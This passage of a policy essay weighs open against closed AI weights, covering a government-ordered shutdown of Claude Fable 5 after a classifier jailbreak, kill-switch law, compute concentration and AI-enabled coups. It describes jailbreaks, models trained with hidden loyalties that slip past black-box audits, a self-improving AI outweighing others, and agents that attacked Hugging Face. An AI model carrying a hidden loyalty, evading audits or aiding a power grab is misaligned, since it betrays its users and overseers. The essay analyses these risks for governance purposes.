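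Price may also matter. AISI estimated that one long attack run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek didn't get as far. Cheap models let a volunteer check a small program for flaws, but also let a criminal try thousands of targets that once weren't worth the effort.

### Weapons that move faster than vaccines

The official tests of Kimi K3 and AISI's comparison of open and closed models covered only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. The evidence on biology is older or less complete. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss used a 2025 model, and CivAI's poliovirus test did not establish whether the model's instructions would work. Neither gives a good estimate of how much the strongest open-weight models of December 2026 add to the danger.

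In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei worries that if a model can help substantially, people could quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example of a best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines.

The last row of the table supports him. Even a 12-month lag leaves a year of exposure, so holding a model back for a few months would make little difference, though it could be enough for Firefox.

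The table is also too optimistic about vaccines. Mozilla can use a closed model to look for flaws and fix them before attackers find them, but nobody can finish a vaccine against an engineered virus before knowing what the virus is. If work starts only when people fall ill, the exposure lasts the full two years, however long the lag was. Defenders can still use the lag for more general preparations, such as Buterin's air filters, stocks of masks, and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine.

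Zuckerberg answers that governments should control dangerous physical materials and approve treatments faster. If faster approval cut the time defenders need from two years to one, the exposure with a six-month lag would fall from 18 months to six, a larger improvement than doubling the lag would bring. But making billions of doses and getting them to people also takes time.

Controls on materials do not shorten the period of exposure, but they make an attack during it less likely. They would work well if making a weapon always required buying from a few suppliers, such as companies that make DNA to order, because a government could require those companies to check orders and customers. If Amodei is right that widely available materials are enough, the controls would work badly. Neither man offers evidence that settles this, and the answer may differ between viruses.

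Amodei wants testing before release to answer such questions. A test could show how much a model helps a novice plan the work, but it would take a separate check of suppliers to learn whether they would notice a suspicious order. If the model helped a lot, governments would need the results of the supplier check before its developer published the weights, because tightening the controls afterwards could take months, and people would already have the model.

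## Who controls the switch? The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict its two most capable models, and Anthropic withdrew them three days after launch, although it thought they were safe. Safety researchers want developers to keep the most powerful models closed partly so that someone can still withdraw them, but they usually imagine a company choosing to do so after it learns of a danger. The withdrawal is some of the best evidence on whether developers keep control of the kill switches they hold.

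### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it for defensive security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

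On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but the company refused.

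The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could legally have kept using them, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 remained available.

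Axios also reported that officials had phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. and given it 90 minutes to take both models down. That detail comes from a single unnamed person at Anthropic, and the company didn't mention a deadline in its statement that night or in its longer account on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. That report supports the claim that officials asked Anthropic to pull the model, but not that they set a deadline.

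If they did set a deadline, it passed at 2:30 p.m. with both models still running. Anthropic was willing to refuse a request but not to defy a legal order, so its refusal would have kept Fable 5 available until about 10 p.m.

### What Amazon had found

Officials gave no details of the threat in their letter. They told Anthropic separately that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards.

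Fable 5's filters are smaller AI systems called classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many probably harmless requests as a margin for error. A narrow jailbreak gets one kind of answer past the classifiers, and may yield only answers that were blocked because of this margin. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, and Anthropic wrote that nobody had found one for Fable 5.

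Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had given access only to routine defensive work that didn't require a Mythos-class model.

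Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw Amazon's report through Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. She thought the government's response was far out of proportion.

One official, however, told Axios that the administration didn't consider other companies' models a national security threat because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, the few flaws in Amazon's report mattered less than the abilities that the safeguards blocked and a better jailbreak might unlock. Anthropic itself expected somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually. A person familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had dismissed the report as an isolated finding and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

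Officials may also have had a reason they didn't give. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible concern that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the jailbreak, but its sources are anonymous and nobody has confirmed it. If it is true, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models answers only part of the government's case.

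### The conditions for return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of American users, made up of more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passed the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The company admitted that the classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

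Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named three other conditions. Anthropic had to search for security risks and fix them, tell the government when it saw people misusing its models, and help to write standards for later ones. In its own, longer list, the company promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff and computing power to the government's tests, and share its reports on attackers with the government before publishing them.

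Most of this has little to do with the flaws Amazon found. Anthropic favours government testing and might have agreed to much of it anyway, but it was negotiating while its best product was off the market. So a government that can have a model switched off can ask for a lot in return for letting the company switch it back on.

### Did the shutdown reduce any danger?

The shutdown probably removed little marginal risk. It prevented misuse of Fable 5 while the model was off, but someone who wanted the kind of help described in Amazon's report could have got it from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 the same evening.

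Most of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which badly wanted its models back. But anyone with access to the same models could repeat its tests, and Moussouris reached a similar view. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did agree, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency order.

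The shutdown had two possible benefits. For more than two weeks, nobody could discover a worse jailbreak by experimenting on Fable 5, and Anthropic had a strong reason to improve its classifier quickly. Improving the classifier didn't require a shutdown, because Anthropic can update its classifiers while a model is running. Preventing experiments would matter a great deal if someone had been close to finding a universal jailbreak, but there is no public evidence that anyone was.

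The shutdown also hurt cyber defenders. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse its decision. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos said the government had set a precedent that American models couldn't do defensive security research.

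Some security specialists criticized the letter. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quoted Zack Korman, a co-founder of the AI security startup Embroidery, who said the letter's claims contradicted one another and that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway. Davi Ottenheimer opposed the order too, but he accused some signatories of playing down hacking abilities they had previously described as a threat.

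Korman has a point. Fable 5 was available to every defender, but Anthropic had set its classifiers to block ambiguous security work, including many searches for vulnerabilities. The defenders who lost most were therefore probably the few with Mythos 5, who went without their strongest tool for two weeks because of a jailbreak in a different product.

### What decentralizers and defenders of recall can each claim

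People who distrust gatekeepers saw the order as confirmation of an old warning. Anthropic thought its models were safe, but a government used the company's control over them to cut off users around the world, who had no say in the decision. The government could not have cut off access to weights that people had already downloaded.

Three days after the shutdown, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) argued that the kill switch and its effects on Europe's autonomy were "no longer a hypothesis". The council described the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. It also thought talk of existential risk was being used to justify locking down the most advanced models, which limits competition and open innovation. That second complaint fits this case less well, because the government's stated concern was hacking and the order didn't restrict any open-weight models.

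Nolan (2026) collected reactions from across Europe in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, said Europeans had always known that they depended on American technology but had never felt what it was like to be on "the side that actually has to face the kill switch". The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI with electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore.

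Many politicians placed their hopes in Mistral, although its models were behind the American ones. The European Commission had published a plan on 3 June that included tripling Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. But only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet its strong standard for European control. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who founded the Eurostack Industry Initiative, called the package "very feeble". Wachter doubted that Europe should try to match the largest American models. She preferred smaller ones that need less computing power, along with alliances between like-minded countries.

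Smaller models would also make open weights more useful as protection. Nolan cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A European company that downloads a very large model and runs it on an American cloud is safe from the model's developer, but the US government could still put pressure on the cloud company.

The harm to users in June was also limited. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals and companies in Britain had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. But none of them could have depended on it very heavily after three days of access, and the older Claude models still worked. An order against a model that a hospital had used for a year, or against every Claude model at once, would do much more harm.

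Defenders of recall can point out that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within five hours that evening, even though it objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If Amazon had instead discovered that Fable 5 would guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, such a fast recall would have been extremely valuable. No order could achieve anything similar with Muse Spark Open. If the recall was a mistake, it was also reversible. Customers got Fable 5 back after 18 days, with better protection against the technique that had worried officials.

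Although the model has been restored, a company that has seen one shutdown has to plan for another. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that acting alone might give the United States more leverage in the short term but encourage its allies to rely less on American AI later.

These two lessons are compatible. The switch worked well technically, and Anthropic did not have the final say over its use. People still disagree about whether governments will mostly use such power against real dangers. The order against Fable 5 reflects poorly on their judgement. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw it as another attempt to punish Anthropic, which was already fighting the administration in court. Dean Ball, a former administration adviser, couldn't tell whether the order targeted Anthropic specifically or came from extreme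 caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by describing its product as a kind of weapon.

### The Department of War's fear of its own supplier

In the earlier dispute, officials feared that Anthropic would use a switch against them. The company supplied Claude to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses, and the company refused. In early March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, which excluded it from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department.

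In a 40-page court filing that March, the Defense Department's lawyers wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable its technology" or change how the model behaved, even during a military operation, if the company felt that its limits were being crossed. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* and Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* both quoted the passage.

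The fear arose after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum in which Emil Michael, a senior official in the department, wrote that this made him wonder whether the company might "cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Press reports in the court record linked the episode to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

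None of this shows that Anthropic had ever switched off a military system or planned to. The department also kept using Claude after declaring it a risk. Fortune (2026) reported that Hegseth allowed a six-month phase-out to avoid disrupting critical operations, while the military was reportedly using Claude to process intelligence and targeting data in its war with Iran. Officials who expected imminent sabotage would probably have moved faster, though replacing software during a war is difficult and they may have had no good alternative.

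Anthropic replied in April that it had no such power. According to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026), the company told the appeals court in Washington that it could not monitor or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Anthropic added that the Pentagon could test each model before using it.

If that is right, the military was more like someone who had downloaded the weights than like an ordinary Claude customer, because Anthropic could not turn off Claude on a classified network, even though it could turn off Fable 5 for hundreds of millions of people in an evening.

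The court nevertheless upheld the designation by two to one on 25 September, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department couldn't rely on systems "trapped in amber". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Testing might therefore fail to reveal a restriction Anthropic had trained into it. The majority accepted that the company meant well, but held that the law covers a supplier who limits what a product does, whatever the reason.

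This reasoning is awkward for supporters of open weights. An army that downloaded Muse Spark Open would be free of any switch, but it would still depend on Meta for the next version, and a supplier's influence over later versions decided this case.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was meant for deception and sabotage and that Anthropic had been honest and open about its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced it would have to accept the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". On 27 August, a federal judge in California had already set aside a separate designation made under a narrower law. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the conservative America First Policy Institute, objected that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential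 supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Anthropic asked for a rehearing of the Washington case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

So officials feared that a supplier could disable or restrict a model in use, and two appeals judges thought the fear reasonable enough to act on. The hospital in Lyon has the same worry but far less bargaining power. The Department of War could demand that a model run on its own network, test it and ban the supplier from its contracts, while the hospital can only choose another model.

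### Who should pull a switch that the law requires?

Some members of Congress want to require kill switches. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow a model that the government considered too dangerous. The bill would also require the companies to build the means to do so. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced it in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

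In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) ask who would pull a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. They call the current answers "dangerously unclear". The shutdown of Fable 5 shows why each question matters.

In June the government made the decision alone, and Anthropic had a few hours to comply. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic accepts that the government should have this power, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

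Requiring a judge to approve a shutdown first would be safer for users but might be too slow for an agent that is already spreading. A law could let an official stop a model for a few days and require a court to approve anything longer. Had this law existed in June, a judge would have examined Amazon's report within the first week. Instead, Anthropic and the government settled the matter between themselves in 18 days.

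The second question is harder than it looks because better identity checks would make a developer's switch both more precise and more useful as a weapon against other countries. The June order targeted foreigners, and Americans lost the models only because Anthropic couldn't tell which customers were foreign. If the company had checked everyone's passport, it could have kept serving Americans and cut off everyone else. Fewer Americans would have had a reason to complain, and the restrictions might have lasted longer. Buterin's brake avoids this problem because it can't stop one country's machines alone. Lawmakers would also have to say whether a company must be able to stop copies outside its control, the point that caused so much trouble with SB 1047.

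Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which could help officials decide when a shutdown is justified. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would have scored close to zero on the first measure, which would have been a strong argument against an emergency order. But the companies drafting the scale sell the models it would be applied to, and because it covers only jailbreaks, it would not help an official decide what to do about a model that had started to act against its developer's instructions.

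## Does publishing weights spread power?

Opponents of kill switches often argue that publishing weights spreads power and protects users from orders like the one against Fable 5. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that open weights bring new firms into the market, let communities in developing regions adapt advanced models, and give more people influence over how companies build and govern AI.

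Publishing weights seems to do a lot to widen access, a fair amount to help people leave a supplier, and much less to give anyone power comparable to a leading lab's. Evidence for one of these benefits is not evidence for the others. A clinic in Nairobi that can use a good model has access to a capability, and if it can also switch suppliers on reasonable terms, it has some protection against a bad supplier, but neither makes it a rival to OpenAI.

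### Access to a capability

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People who could never raise that much can start from published weights instead. In its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, the Centre for Future Generations, where Özcan works, gives the example of Singapore, whose national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

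The best figures come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which analysed Hugging Face's own records of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60% of cumulative downloads. Their share then fell steeply, while the share of developers outside the top twenty rose from about 20% to more than half. The paper counts downloads of an adapted model towards the original developer's share, so repackaging other people's work doesn't explain the change.

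Downloads are a rough measure of power, though. Downloading a small tool for touching up images counts as much as downloading a large language model, and many of the most popular downloads were image tools. The figures also leave out closed models, which may account for most of the power.

A hosted service often gives people access to a model just as well as open weights do. Meta plans to reach billions of people through hosted services, and few of them would want to run a model themselves. Open weights add most for users whose needs a hosted service doesn't meet, such as a hospital that can't send out patient records or a university adapting a model to a language with few speakers. These users still need someone to set the model up, and CFG observes that most European organisations would have to find engineers, who are already scarce, or make do with a patchwork of outside tools.

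### Leaving a supplier

The investors at a16z say that open AI can help combat market concentration and lower prices. Alderson writes in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that dozens of companies host open-weight models, generally for less than a tenth of a frontier model's price per token. He compares these models to generic medicines, which hold down the price of older brand-name drugs and push the big drug companies towards new ones.

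Suppose a law firm can rent an open-weight model for $1 per unit of work, and a closed model's better answers are worth another $6 per unit to it. The firm won't pay more than $7 per unit for the closed model. The open-weight model can hold the price down even if the firm never switches, as long as the closed lab believes that it could. If the open-weight model disappeared, only competition between the closed labs would hold the price down.

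The pressure has not stopped the closed labs from growing. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60% of the money venture capitalists committed to American startups in the first half of 2026. Its author had suggested in early 2025 that DeepSeek's cheap model might be an "extinction-level event" for investors in the leading labs, but both labs have greatly increased their revenue since. Open-weight models may well keep prices down for routine work while customers still pay much more for the best model available. It is hard to say how much higher prices would be without open-weight models, because the closed labs also compete with one another.

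The evidence on continuity is clearer, because a developer can discontinue a hosted model but not a downloaded copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) treats this as a reason not to release the weights of the most capable systems, but a customer may want the weights for the same reason.

A supplier can also make a model worse without withdrawing it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objected less to the policy than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to set it. A supplier cannot do this to people who run downloaded weights, because their copy changes only when they change it.

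In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that if AI becomes central to the economy, this kind of ownership might be the difference between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". He remains neutral on publishing weights because he also expects criminals to use them. His comparison fits people who own suitable machines better than those who rent them.

### Computing power, data and distribution

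David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known objection in their 2024 article "Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed". They argued that openness by itself does little to reduce the concentration of power in AI, because a few large companies would still control the computing power, the data and the routes to customers. Those companies can also gain from openness when outsiders improve their models for free or build products that run on their clouds.

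Later figures mostly support them on computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI also says that even OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. So a company that switches from Claude to Kimi and runs Kimi on Amazon's servers no longer depends on Anthropic but still depends on Amazon. Axios suggests that Microsoft and Meta probably backed the July letter because they expect open models to increase demand.

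However, a country or a large company can apparently compete in AI with a small fraction of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced labs together probably used less than half, though their share was growing. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, yet they publish most of the strongest open-weight models. A hospital, a university or a startup still can't compete, because even 1% of the total costs more than it can afford.

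Training data has become less open, even among downloadable models. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available, disclosed training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Distribution is harder to measure, but CFG thinks the leading providers' advantage increasingly comes from what surrounds the weights, including the infrastructure to run them, safety tools, and the paperwork that lets a bank or ministry buy the product.

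*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates the objection for models whose training data and computing power stay with the developer. It argues that publishing such a model has "redistributed an artifact without redistributing the capacity to produce or contest it". The paper is right about producing, since nobody can train the next Kimi from the weights of the current one. But it goes too far on contesting, because outsiders with the weights can test a model as often as they like, publish its faults, and retrain it if they dislike how it answers political questions, though they may not be able to find out why it answers that way.

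Supporters of open weights often accept much of this. Microsoft and the other signatories of the July letter asked for shared datasets and wider access to computing power, which they wouldn't need if weights were enough. Konwinski wants a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons with frontier-scale computing power, so that scientists could work on advanced AI without joining a private lab. It might train useful models and check the labs' claims, but he concedes that it could not match the largest labs' budgets.

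### Depending on the companies that publish

People who rely on open-weight models need someone to keep publishing new ones. Alderson, writing in mid-2026, thought the supply was shrinking. Meta had kept its new Muse Spark models closed, and Alibaba was increasingly offering models first, and sometimes only, through its own service. Licences were also becoming more restrictive. Moonshot required any business with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name Kimi K2.6 prominently in its product. Alderson worried that China might merge its AI companies into one or two, as it had done with its railway manufacturers, and that the remaining labs could then charge what they liked.

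His warning looks less urgent after Meta and Amazon both published large models in the autumn. But the supply of open models still depends on a few companies' plans. CFG thinks Meta wants to make AI cheap and interchangeable to undercut closed competitors, and that aim could change now that Meta also sells a closed frontier model. Chinese companies could also lose interest in publishing weights, or their government could tell them to stop.

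The market for open-weight models may also be consolidating. Downloads had spread out for several years, but Longpre and colleagues thought DeepSeek and Qwen might be the start of a new concentration. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American models for 15.8%. Most of the other downloads were of models from individuals and international groups.

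CFG argues that uncritical adoption of Chinese open-weight models in Europe "simply substitutes one dependency for another". The EU hosts 5 to 6% of the world's AI computing power, compared with about 75% in the United States. CFG judged Mistral's models to be 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones.

The two dependencies carry different risks. An order from the US government could cut off the hospital in Lyon the same evening. If the Chinese government stopped Moonshot from publishing, the hospital would miss only the next version of Kimi, and it would have perhaps a year to find an alternative before its model became badly outdated. But a Chinese model could contain political bias or a deliberately hidden flaw, and nobody outside the company has seen how it was made.

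CFG proposes using public purchasing, worth about €2 trillion a year across the EU, to support several European developers of open-weight models. Governments would not have to buy open-weight models where closed ones are much better, but their contracts would include a way out. This seems sensible, although having a guaranteed customer doesn't ensure that a developer can get chips, and several small developers might each be too weak to keep up.

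### When one system improves itself

Meta founder Mark Zuckerberg argues that many AI systems can balance one another, but his own essay describes a serious problem for this theory. He writes that a self-improving AI might find ways to get at least 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. Such a system could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on "a fraction of the world's compute".

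He doesn't say how large a fraction. Suppose it is 5%, and count effective capacity as computing power multiplied by efficiency. The self-improving system has 5 × 100 = 500 units. Everyone else has 95 × 1 = 95. The system's share is

500 / (500 + 95) ≈ 84%

Even 1% of the world's computing power would give it slightly more than half. A lab with 10%, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, would need only a ninefold efficiency gain to equal everyone else combined.

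Publishing today's weights would not change this, because the other 95% of the world's computers would still be running today's models. The outcome depends on how much of the improvement reaches them:

| What everyone else can run | Their efficiency | The leading system's share |
|---|---|---|
| Today's models | 1 | 84% |
| An earlier stage of the improved model | 10 | 34% |
| The improved model itself | 100 | 5% |

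The middle row is encouraging for supporters of open weights, since even a much weaker release would end the leader's majority. But the leader's system would keep improving. Alexander points out that people with open weights can use a model "but not improve upon it" as a frontier lab would, so they would have to wait for each release. If efficiency rose tenfold every month, a three-month-old model would be a thousandth as efficient as the newest one. Some of the gain might also come from better chips or data-centre software, which releasing the weights wouldn't share.

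A system with 84% of effective capacity could also still lack power, because it might have no factories, soldiers or permission to act. Extra intelligence may help less and less with some problems. Zuckerberg presents the hundredfold gain as a theoretical possibility.

His answer doesn't rely on publishing weights. He hopes several labs will reach self-improvement at about the same time and check one another. He also wants Meta, the other frontier labs and the cloud companies to build enough computing power that they can devote what they need to self-improvement to stay competitive, while people direct the "significant majority" of that power towards their own goals.

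If the first hope came true, there would be no single winner, but everyone else would benefit little. If two systems each had 5% of the world's computing power and the hundredfold gain, each would have about 46% of effective capacity, and the remaining 90% of the world's computing power would provide about 8%.

The commitment to users would do more to spread power. Suppose the leading labs hold half the world's computing power, all of them have the hundredfold gain, and they use a tenth of their machines for self-improvement and the rest for their customers. The self-improving systems then have about 10% of effective capacity, and people direct nearly all of the remainder. This works only if the labs give customers the improved models. Zuckerberg himself also raises the problem that a lab that devotes too little to self-improvement falls behind, so each lab would be tempted to move machines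 away from its customers.

People would direct this computing power through services that the labs host, so a handful of companies could still turn it off.

### How AI could help a small group seize a state

In "AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power", published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the most extreme form of concentrated power. They start from the fact that coups need the cooperation of many people, who can refuse.

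In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh to explain how coups work without AI. He says soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so plotters seize radio stations and important buildings to make everyone believe that the army already supports them. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest don't know what their colleagues think and do nothing. But the plotters then have to run the country, and Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because of widespread discontent.

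AI could remove these obstacles by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI whose loyalty is secret, and a small group that has powerful AI when its opponents don't.

A president could openly have military robots programmed to obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks this might be completely legal under current American law, and such robots would lack human soldiers' reluctance to act against the constitution. Publishing weights would not prevent this, because the army decides what its robots run. A better safeguard would be a law requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders and several independent officials to approve any change to its instructions.

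An elected leader who wants to escape legal limits usually has to outmanoeuvre courts, legislators and rivals over several years. Davidson argues that much better AI would give the leader's side a big strategic advantage if that side could deny similar AI to its opponents. Published weights would help here because a court or an opposition party could run its own model even if the government objected.

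Published weights would help less against people plotting to gain power if the plotters had a stronger, unreleased model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical company executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next system and uses it to gather power. The company's rivals and the public would have only older models. Internal rules would be more useful against this, such as keeping records of how staff use unreleased models and preventing any small group from using them unsupervised.

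A company could also share its best model with a legislature, the courts and outside auditors without publishing it. Installing copies on those institutions' own machines would be better than giving them hosted accounts, which a government attempting a coup could order the company to close. One branch of government already has something like this, since Anthropic says it can't shut down the Pentagon's copies of Claude. Such a copy would protect a parliament as well as open weights could, and with a better model, but somebody would have to choose which institutions got one, and journalists and opposition parties might be left out.

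A developer, or an employee with enough access, could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve its users. Davidson suggested that it would be enough for 10% of AI systems to be secretly loyal if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Open weights may not expose such loyalties, even though anyone could examine the model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes tests on models of three sizes, built with a hidden loyalty, using black-box methods, which study a model's behaviour without looking at its internal workings. Detection improved when the auditors knew whom the model served, but remained low overall. Checking the training data reliably identified the planted examples.

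That result supports openness about data more than the release of weights. Most downloads are now of models whose training data outsiders can't inspect, while a closed developer could show its data to an independent auditor without publishing anything. But having the weights lets researchers study a model's internal workings, which may eventually become a better way to find hidden loyalties. Until it does, publishing a secretly loyal model could make matters worse by spreading it to thousands of organisations that think they control their own copies.

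### Divided control

Dividing control among several institutions is an old defence against coups. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) explains that with AI, this defence helps only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering.

A country might have three ways to respond if its president misuses the government's AI. A court can order the cloud company to restrict the system, the legislature can use its own model, and army officers can go back to giving orders without AI. But if the legislature's model runs on the same company's servers, the head of that company can block both the court and the legislature. The president may be able to stop the officers, so the two of them together could defeat all three safeguards.

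If the legislature moves its model to machines it owns, the two plotters need somebody else's help. The model could be a downloaded one or a private copy of a closed one, as long as neither the developer nor the cloud company could switch it off. Buying machines for such institutions might therefore protect a democracy more than another public release would.

### Could open models help the plotters?

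The usual worry about open weights is that they help criminals or terrorists, not people who want to take over a state. One of the few arguments close to the worry about takeover is in a forum post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI*. The post criticises AI 2027, a widely read scenario about the next few years, for ignoring what hostile groups might do with open models a year behind the frontier. Its examples of what the scenario leaves out include drone assassinations of political leaders.

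According to Davidson, plotters who kill a leader can take power only if soldiers and officials believe that they have won, and a model that everybody can download gives them no advantage over a government that has it too. However, an assassination could create the kind of confusion in which a small armed group succeeds.

A stronger version of the argument concerns a general who wants drones that obey only him. He would need an AI company's help to build them with a closed model, and the company might refuse or notice what he was doing. With an open-weight model, his own engineers could remove any training that made it refuse illegal orders, without anyone outside the unit knowing. The model would only need to be good enough to replace the soldiers who might have refused, even if the government had a better one.
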